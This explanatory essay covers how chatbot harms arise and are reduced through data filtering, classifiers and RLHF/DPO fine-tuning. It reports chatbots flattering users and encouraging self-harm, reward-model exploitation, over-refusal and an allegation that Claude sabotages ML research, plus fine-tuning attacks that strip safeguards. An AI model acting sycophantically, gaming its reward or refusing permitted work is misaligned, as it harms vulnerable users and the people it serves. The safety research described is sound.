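# Removing harmful behaviour from chatbots: training, filtering, testing and the commercial reasons for doing it

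## Where harmful chatbot behaviour comes from and where it can be removed

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The widely used ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to predict what comes next in a passage by training on very large collections of text. A model that drafts letters and explains tax forms can also give instructions for making a bomb, insult the user, state a wrong voting deadline or encourage someone who is thinking of suicide. The problem is older than these products. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it posted racist abuse. The large AI companies now keep permanent teams to reduce harmful behaviour.

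That work raises the questions of how well the methods perform when measured and why companies use them, in particular whether profit and reputation are reason enough. If those are the main reasons, a company will stop making its chatbot safer once doing so no longer benefits the company, and the chatbot may then be much less safe than its users need.

### Three kinds of harm

*Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) sorts harmful output by content and purpose: inaccurate information, biased or toxic text, and text that serves a malicious user. Sorting harms by how they came about is more useful for deciding where to remove them.

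Sometimes a user asks for something dangerous, such as bomb instructions or malicious code, and the chatbot supplies it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) adds political examples, such as fake campaign content and misleading claims about how to vote. The usual remedy is a refusal, in which the chatbot declines all or part of the request. But a request does not always show its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires start the engine, though a mechanic could ask either question.

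In other cases, the user asks an ordinary question and gets a slur or false advice. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) announced a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI services to common voter questions in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) covered the study for the American broadcaster NPR. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Refusing to answer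 is a poor remedy because the question is legitimate and the user needs the right date.

Harm can also build up over a conversation. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message, and the researchers checked samples by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, about seven cases. The study included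 only people who reported serious harm, so its percentages do not carry over to ordinary users.

Many of the messages in such a log look harmless when read alone. *AI Psychosis* (2026) criticises safety research because much of it tests one prompt and one answer, while individually benign answers can accumulate into steady reinforcement of a false belief. OpenAI has admitted that the effects of safety training "may degrade" during a long exchange, in a blog post quoted by *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. The company gave the example of a chatbot that correctly names a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its own rules. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates meant to catch risk that emerges over time.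 In August, *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed 677 stretches of real user conversations to current chatbots and still found behaviour typical of delusional spirals.

### Why a text predictor produces harmful text

Developers build a chatbot's model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the text of a huge number of documents, many of them from the open internet. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the total penalty,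 and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

That penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, kind or safe. An insult on a forum and a page of wrong medical advice are token sequences to predict, just like a sentence in an encyclopaedia. A model that has learned to predict all three well can also produce them, given a suitable opening.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how readily models at this stage produce toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, gave the first half of each to five pretrained models and sampled 25 short continuations from each model. Perspective, a widely used automatic detector of toxic language, scored the continuations. When the opening words were harmless, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic ranged from 44% to 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-3 it was 50%,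 which implies an average chance of at least 2.7% for any single continuation. Perspective makes mistakes. Its scores matched the researchers' judgements on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's text, and detectors of this sort overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities.

The team also varied the training text, which gave further evidence that it is to blame. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered GPT-2's rate for harmless openings from 47% to 22%, while further training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. The opening words also matter, since a model set to write in the style of Wikipedia still reached 44%.

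A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing a list of homework exercises. Developers teach it to answer by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. They show the model good answers to imitate, or reward the answers that people prefer, usually with the help of a reward model that predicts people's ratings. They also use fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse some requests.

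However, tuning a chatbot on human approval can also add harms. Bengio and colleagues point out that approval is an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and models tuned on it sometimes pander to the user. Their example is a chatbot that praises a haiku without noticing that it has the wrong number of syllables. Pandering is much more dangerous when the user presents a theory about being watched.

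The way chatbots handle a conversation probably makes this worse. The model normally writes each reply to fit the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has already agreed that the user is a prophet, that agreement is part of the text it has to continue. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 390,000 messages from 19 people. Users could set off a delusion in the moment, but the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest factor in sustaining it through the conversation. The study observed people who were already in trouble, so it cannot settle what caused what, but the pattern is what one would expect if chatbots build on their own earlier replies.

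### The path of a message and the four places to intervene

Suppose a user asks a chatbot app for a program that sends the same advertisement to ten thousand strangers. Before passing this message to the model, the app adds system instructions, written by the company, that include the date and how to behave, among other things. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page of its documentation, confirms that the Claude apps do this at the start of every conversation.

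Next, a safety classifier checks whether the message breaks the company's content policy. The classifier can be a separate model or a small detector inside the main one. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several versions of Claude running at once as classifiers, each detecting one type of harm. If one flags possible spam, the system can add instructions that steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the model from replying.

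If the message passes, the model writes its answer. An output check can then withhold the answer or remove parts of it before the user sees it. Products differ in which of these checks they run. Some companies also review activity afterwards. Anthropic, for example, summarises individual exchanges and searches the summaries for accounts whose activity looks harmful only in aggregate, as in a spam operation. It can then issue a warning or close the account.

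A company can therefore intervene in four places.

- It can change the training data, leaving out documents that teach abuse or dangerous skills. Bengio and colleagues report that this works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.
- It can fine-tune the model to answer differently. Like a change in the data, this alters the weights, so it goes wherever the model goes.
- It can screen conversations in use, with classifiers and system instructions. These sit around the model, and the company can revise them without training it again.
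- It can test, before release and after. Testing removes nothing by itself, but it tells the company where the other three have failed. Before it launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could make spam easier to produce, and built new detection methods before the launch.

### The model and the product

The same model can be safe in one chatbot and unsafe in another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Providers, the companies that train models and sell access to them, also offer the model through a developer interface, or API. A deploying firm uses this interface to build the model into its own product, such as a shop's customer-service assistant.

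Some safeguards in Anthropic's own apps don't apply when other firms use Claude through the API. For example, updates to the apps' system instructions don't affect the API. Anthropic suggests that these firms screen their users' prompts before sending them to Claude, switch on additional safety filters and set up human review, which leaves much of the work to them. Other safeguards apply to the API but work differently there. *AI safety controls become transparent* reports that since June 2026, Anthropic's web app has visibly sent certain restricted requests to a less capable model, while the API returns an error message for the same requests. Previously, the switch was silent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company made the change after a backlash.

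Safeguards can also lapse inside a provider. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month period when the company's contractors used its models without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons.

The effect of the safeguards around a model varies by task. Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run a political influence campaign with no human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half. Safeguards appear to make less difference to false voting advice, since a filter that looks for malicious requests won't flag an honest question about a deadline. When the October study found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting a third of the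 time, Anthropic objected that the researchers had done some of their testing through the API, where some safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's web and API answers and found them comparable.

### Two ways to be wrong

Each of these methods can fail by letting harmful output through or by blocking harmless output. When the model itself refuses a harmless request, the error is called an over-refusal. A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags as harmful.

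The second error is easy to underrate because harmful requests are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations. That figure rests on a handful of cases in a sample of 250,000 conversations, but it is good enough for an illustration. Suppose a million conversations contain harmful requests at that rate, and a hypothetical classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

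| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless conversations | 1,000 | 998,980 | 999,980 |

The classifier correctly allows 99.9% of harmless conversations, yet more than 98% of the conversations it blocks are harmless. For half of the conversations it blocks to be harmful, it could block no more than about one harmless conversation in 55,000. A classifier typically gives each message a score, and the company chooses the score at which blocking begins. Lowering that threshold might catch the two harmful conversations it missed, while also blocking many more harmless ones.

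Small tests can miss rare errors. Anthropic checks whether its models answer harmful requests or refuse legitimate ones by pairing 300 harmful election requests with 300 legitimate ones, and reports that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. But a model that wrongly declined one legitimate request in a thousand would still make no mistakes on 300 of them about three times in four.

Users notice blocked requests and can leave. In November 2026 the developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models "sabotage" machine learning research. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", and that it had limited some research skills of one model, Fable 5.2, in training. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Schirano had by then built a tool that sends such work to other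 models.

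## Filtering the training data

Developers can first act to prevent harmful output by leaving harmful text out of the pretraining data. A model that was never trained on instructions for making a nerve agent should not be able to provide them, however cleverly a request is worded. Training a model to refuse gives less assurance, because the knowledge stays in the weights and someone may find a way to extract it.

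### From a harm score to a trained model

Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so a program scores each document for harm. The developers choose a threshold, remove or rewrite the documents that score above it, and train a model from scratch on the result. They also train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered text and compare the two to see what effect the filter had.

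*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The team built several classifiers and tested them on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written policy, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means that a classifier catches every harmful document and flags no harmless one. Running it on the whole collection would have cost too much, but a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and was cheap enough to use.

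The team also combined the small model and Claude in a two-step filter. The model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered text, the opposite of what they wanted. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. A classifier's score on a test set is therefore weak evidence that the filter will work, and developers have to train a model to find out whether it does.

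A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold the team settled on, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gives 25%. The share of the above-chance score that survived the filter was

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter reduced the model's margin above chance by about a third. It caused no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose or code.

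This is a modest effect on a model that knew little to begin with. Assuming the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the share of answers it knew fell from 11.6% to 7.7%. Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points, so the relative reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The experiment shows that a filter can reduce dangerous knowledge without obvious damage elsewhere, but two thirds of the measured knowledge remained.

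### Models that anyone can retrain

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't screen conversations on someone else's computer, and users can train the model further, which often stops it from refusing harmful requests.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether the effects of filtering survive such training. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and 550 billion tokens of training data. They wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and used less dangerous virology and laboratory knowledge as a stand-in.

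Their filter had two steps. A program first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the collection, were kept. A classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. Because the search left it so few documents to check, the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

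On the standard biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance, while retaining their general knowledge.

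The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but the same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

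Running ten thousand steps is still not a large obstacle for an attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect suitable training text to be harder to get than computing time. The collection they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much of this material an attacker would need.

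Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and, with each question, gave the models a research abstract containing the answer. The filtered models then did well because they could still read and reason about unfamiliar text. A chatbot with web search could find such a text itself, although the user could probably find it too. Circuit breaking helped in this test by impairing the models' use of the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

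### Removing words instead of documents

If an article about growing vegetables in water mentions *E. coli* in one sentence, a document filter must keep or drop the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove only the few words about disease. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two approaches in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

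The researchers filtered tokens in two ways. In the first, the model still read the medical words but received no penalty for failing to predict them, so training did not directly teach it to produce them. The second method also replaced the words with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one generated the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

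In the study, the largest model with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute (the amount of calculation used in training). This is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size, so filtering became more effective as the models got larger, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters.

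The 7,000-fold figure appears to rest on extending a trend line beyond the data. The models in the study span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so an unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any of them. The figure also doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute to put the knowledge back. Rathi and Radford tested this separately by fine-tuning their models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The advantage of document filtering was therefore much smaller than the more than tenfold one in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two studies used different subjects, models and rival safeguards.

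Developers may be able to make relearning even harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal pretraining on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

The effect of filtering on much larger models is less certain. They may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labelling errors made their filter noticeably less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, with some loss of other abilities. Some developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability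 of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. Whether the results from language models also apply to biological models is an open question, according to the same study.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even after filtering has removed material on that subject from its training data, though the result depended on the filtering method. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model whose filtered tokens were replaced with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi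 and Radford think that a token-filtered model can recognise medicine by its unfamiliar vocabulary. Toxic text is harder to recognise this way, because most of its words also occur in harmless text.

### Why toxicity is harder to filter out

Filtering has worked less well against toxicity than against specialised knowledge. In Gehman and colleagues' experiment, further training on non-toxic documents only about halved GPT-2's toxicity rate. Later work suggests that removing all toxic text may even make it harder to produce a safe model.

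Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained models on collections with different amounts of toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic at first, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove after pretraining. Toxicity was also less entangled with other features in these models' representations, which probably helped the later methods target it. However, the results suggest that too much toxic text can make a model harder to steer.

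Another option is to rewrite harmful text so that the model learns about a subject without learning to imitate the original. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 to 5 for harm, taking the higher score from two classifiers to miss fewer harmful documents. They then used a language model to rewrite unsafe text with explanations and context. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. They also turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into articles with a moral lesson.

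The team also added a marker to harmful passages. A model that has learned where the marker belongs can estimate, while writing, whether its text is likely to become harmful. The program that runs the model can then discard the riskiest continuations. Together, these measures reduced the attack success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. This rate is the share of deliberate attempts to obtain a prohibited answer that succeed in a given test. The model kept its scores on standard tests but refused somewhat more harmless requests. These results do not show how much the rewriting achieved by itself. O'Brien and colleagues later attacked filtered models from this project and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

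Some of the same researchers then asked when in pretraining these measures should begin. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They gave one model the rewritten text and refusals from the start. Others were trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and one was trained on only safe text throughout.

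The best time to start the measures depends on how the developer plans to run the model. With ordinary text generation, the models were safest at the end of pretraining when the measures began 20% or 60% of the way through, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, starting at 20% worked best. However, when the program used the marker to discard risky continuations, it was better to start at the beginning, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

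The model trained only on safe text missed the refusals and explanations as well as the harmful material. Its poor result is good evidence that removing harmful text is not enough, but it does not show that a model benefits from training on abuse in its original form. The direct evidence here for that claim comes from Li and colleagues. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) offers some indirect support, having found that large models with enough training can benefit from web text that developers usually discard as low-quality, though it studied the quality of text, not its harmfulness.

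O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for biology because it targets knowledge rather than propensities, meaning the ways a model tends to behave. Knowledge of a laboratory procedure is precise and comes from a small number of documents, and a model can't work out the steps without them. Being abusive, or trying to comply with a harmful request, doesn't take such precise knowledge. To write an insult, for example, a model needs little more than ordinary English and a few quarrels in its training data.

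This explanation is plausible and fits Bengio and colleagues' view that filtering suits broad areas of knowledge better than narrow behaviours, but it remains a conjecture. The biology tests measured what a model knew, while many of the other tests measured whether it would comply, and the models differed in size and training. None of these experiments removed specialised knowledge and toxicity separately from otherwise identical models. For now, the evidence favours removing text that teaches rare and dangerous skills, and treating abusive text more selectively, using rewriting and later training to shape how the model behaves.

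### Whose text the filters remove

Harm filters also remove harmless text, and this affects some groups more than others. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that efforts to detoxify language models removed text by and about minorities. A filter that mistakes a dialect or the name of a minority for abuse leaves the model with fewer examples of how those people write and what others write about them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu's team showed this can make a model perform worse for the community concerned.

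Later checks have found that newer filters also remove text about some groups more than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. All five filters that looked for harmful language removed mentions of women at the highest rates. One of them, a list of sexual words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the gap came from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Removing such pages may be reasonable, but it changes how often and in what roles women appear in the training text.

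The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues examined how four pretraining filters and three classifiers of the kind that screen live conversations treat mentions of gender and region. Among sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, a list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. The list caught 99.3% of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, while Dolma, a classifier that judges toxicity more generally, caught 8.1%. How much text about these groups is lost therefore depends largely on which filter a developer chooses, and a crude word list seems an especially bad choice.

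Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. This figure probably overstates the filters' error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Both audits measured mentions of people, not the dialects people write in, so they don't show whether filters still discard minority dialects as they did in 2021. Stranisci and Hardmeier name the developers of the Dolma collection as an exception for testing their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

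Outsiders can seldom run such checks on commercial models, because companies publish little about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of a harm filter for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had begun to mention filtering for harmful content, but none said precisely what they removed or how they measured success. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific. The company removed sexual content and personal data before training Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, but left filters for individual harms to future work. Protection against those harms therefore has to come from later training and from whoever runs the model.

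## Fine-tuning on human ratings and written rules

Filtering limits what a model can learn, but a chatbot's manner comes mostly from fine-tuning. Developers can give the model good answers to imitate, reward the answers people prefer, or write rules and have another model apply them. Most providers combine these methods.

### Imitating good answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts, has people write a good answer to each one, and trains the pretrained model to predict those answers, using the same penalty as in pretraining. The model then answers new prompts in the manner of the examples. If some of the examples politely decline to explain how to make a bomb, the model will tend to decline similar requests.

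OpenAI began this way when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for their ability to spot harmful output, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on their answers to about 13,000 prompts. Raters preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt to help it follow instructions.

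Examples show the model what a good answer looks like, but they don't show it which of its own answers are bad. They are also slow to write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. Developers have built the next stage of training on such comparisons.

### Training on comparisons

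Preference training usually starts from the supervised model. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, the developer trains a reward model to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

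For each comparison, the reward model's training penalty is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ is the answer the rater rejected, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the rater's choice.

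Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to drink alcohol with a sleeping pill. Answer A warns that the combination can slow breathing, and answer B says that one drink is fine. The reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater chooses A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater chooses B. In the second case, training will push the two scores closer together or reverse their order.

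Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. To save time, they also had raters rank four to nine answers at once, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

The next stage changes the chatbot's model. In its basic form, training looks for the model that gives the highest average value of

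r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model would have written it. The average runs over many prompts and over the answers that the model in training writes to them. The number β sets the price of moving away from the supervised model. Averaged in this way, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

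To continue the example, suppose training has raised the probability of answer A from 0.01 to 0.04. (Real probabilities of whole answers are far smaller, but the penalty depends only on the ratio.) The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.14 and the net reward for A is 1.5 − 0.14 = 1.36. The developer includes the penalty because the reward model has only learned to score answers like those the raters saw. Without the penalty, the chatbot's model can drift towards strange answers that score well but that no rater would like.

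### Dropping the separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. They began with a known result about the objective above. For any reward r, the best possible model is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^( r(x, y) ÷ β ) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, because it is a sum over every answer the model could write. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

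r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Both answers in a comparison share the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) ÷ π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) ÷ π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

The only models in this loss are the one being trained and a frozen copy of its starting version. At the start the two are identical, so both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With a β of 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. The developer can train on a stored set of comparisons, without having the model write new answers during training.

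DPO did at least as well as the usual form of RLHF in tests on summaries, short dialogues and the tone of film reviews, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It still needs good comparisons, and any bias in the raters' choices carries over to the model.

### What the first rated chatbots gained

InstructGPT's reward model learned from human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the largest version, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where every fact should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

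The gains in safety were smaller. InstructGPT generated about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias. This is unsurprising because Ouyang and colleagues had told the raters who produced the training data to put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful.

Anthropic added harmlessness as a separate goal. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to get the model to help with harmful acts such as bank robbery, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two answers. The model trained on both sets was helpful, and much less harmful than one trained on helpfulness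 alone.

The two goals conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, though a model trained on both could learn both. Early versions of the chatbot were also so cautious that they would recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed their data collection method. "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores well on harmlessness. Because the crowdworkers had always steered towards the worse answer, the data contained few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the objection and tries to talk the user out of the plan. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

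### How ratings produce sycophancy

Raters record which answer they prefer, and they sometimes prefer a false one. Anthropic had told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The reward model learned to score some false answers highly too. For one test question, about how American presidential elections work, it scored a fluent explanation with wrong figures much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Its three most confident errors in that test were all of this kind.

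The same process can also teach the model to agree with users and flatter them. A user who asks for an opinion on a business plan may well rate praise above an accurate list of faults. The reward model cannot check whether the plan is good. It learns which features of an answer predict approval, and if agreement is one of them, it gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

Preference training can turn a slight preference in the ratings into a strong habit. Suppose the supervised model is equally likely to agree with a mistaken user or to correct them, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the formulas above, an accurate reward model scores agreement higher by log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. With a β of 1, the model that maximises the objective agrees 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference rate. With a β of 0.1, the odds of agreeing become e^(0.41 ÷ 0.1),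 or about 58 to 1, and the model agrees 98% of the time.

Real training normally stops before it reaches this optimum, and agreement is only one of many things that affect a rating. But the penalty is often weak. Bai and colleagues set theirs at 0.001, so low that they thought it might be unnecessary. To measure the effect of training heavily against a reward model, they also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the chatbot. At first the chatbot's scores rose on both reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, the unused model began to give lower scores than the one used in training, which showed that the chatbot was increasingly exploiting quirks of the latter.

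Outsiders can't easily establish how much this contributes to sycophancy in current products, although OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users. In a policy brief for Georgetown Law (2025), Nguyen, Meyer and Levine call on companies to audit their training data for implicit or explicit rewards for agreement, and ask what percentage of the data rewards agreement, flattery or emotional reinforcement. A company could answer part of that question by giving experts the relevant facts and having them re-rate a sample of its comparisons.

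### Replacing raters with written rules

RLHF also typically needs tens of thousands of human ratings, and nobody can read through them and say what a model will learn from them as a whole. If the company changes its mind about what counts as harmful, it has to collect new ratings. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the ratings for harmlessness with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution.

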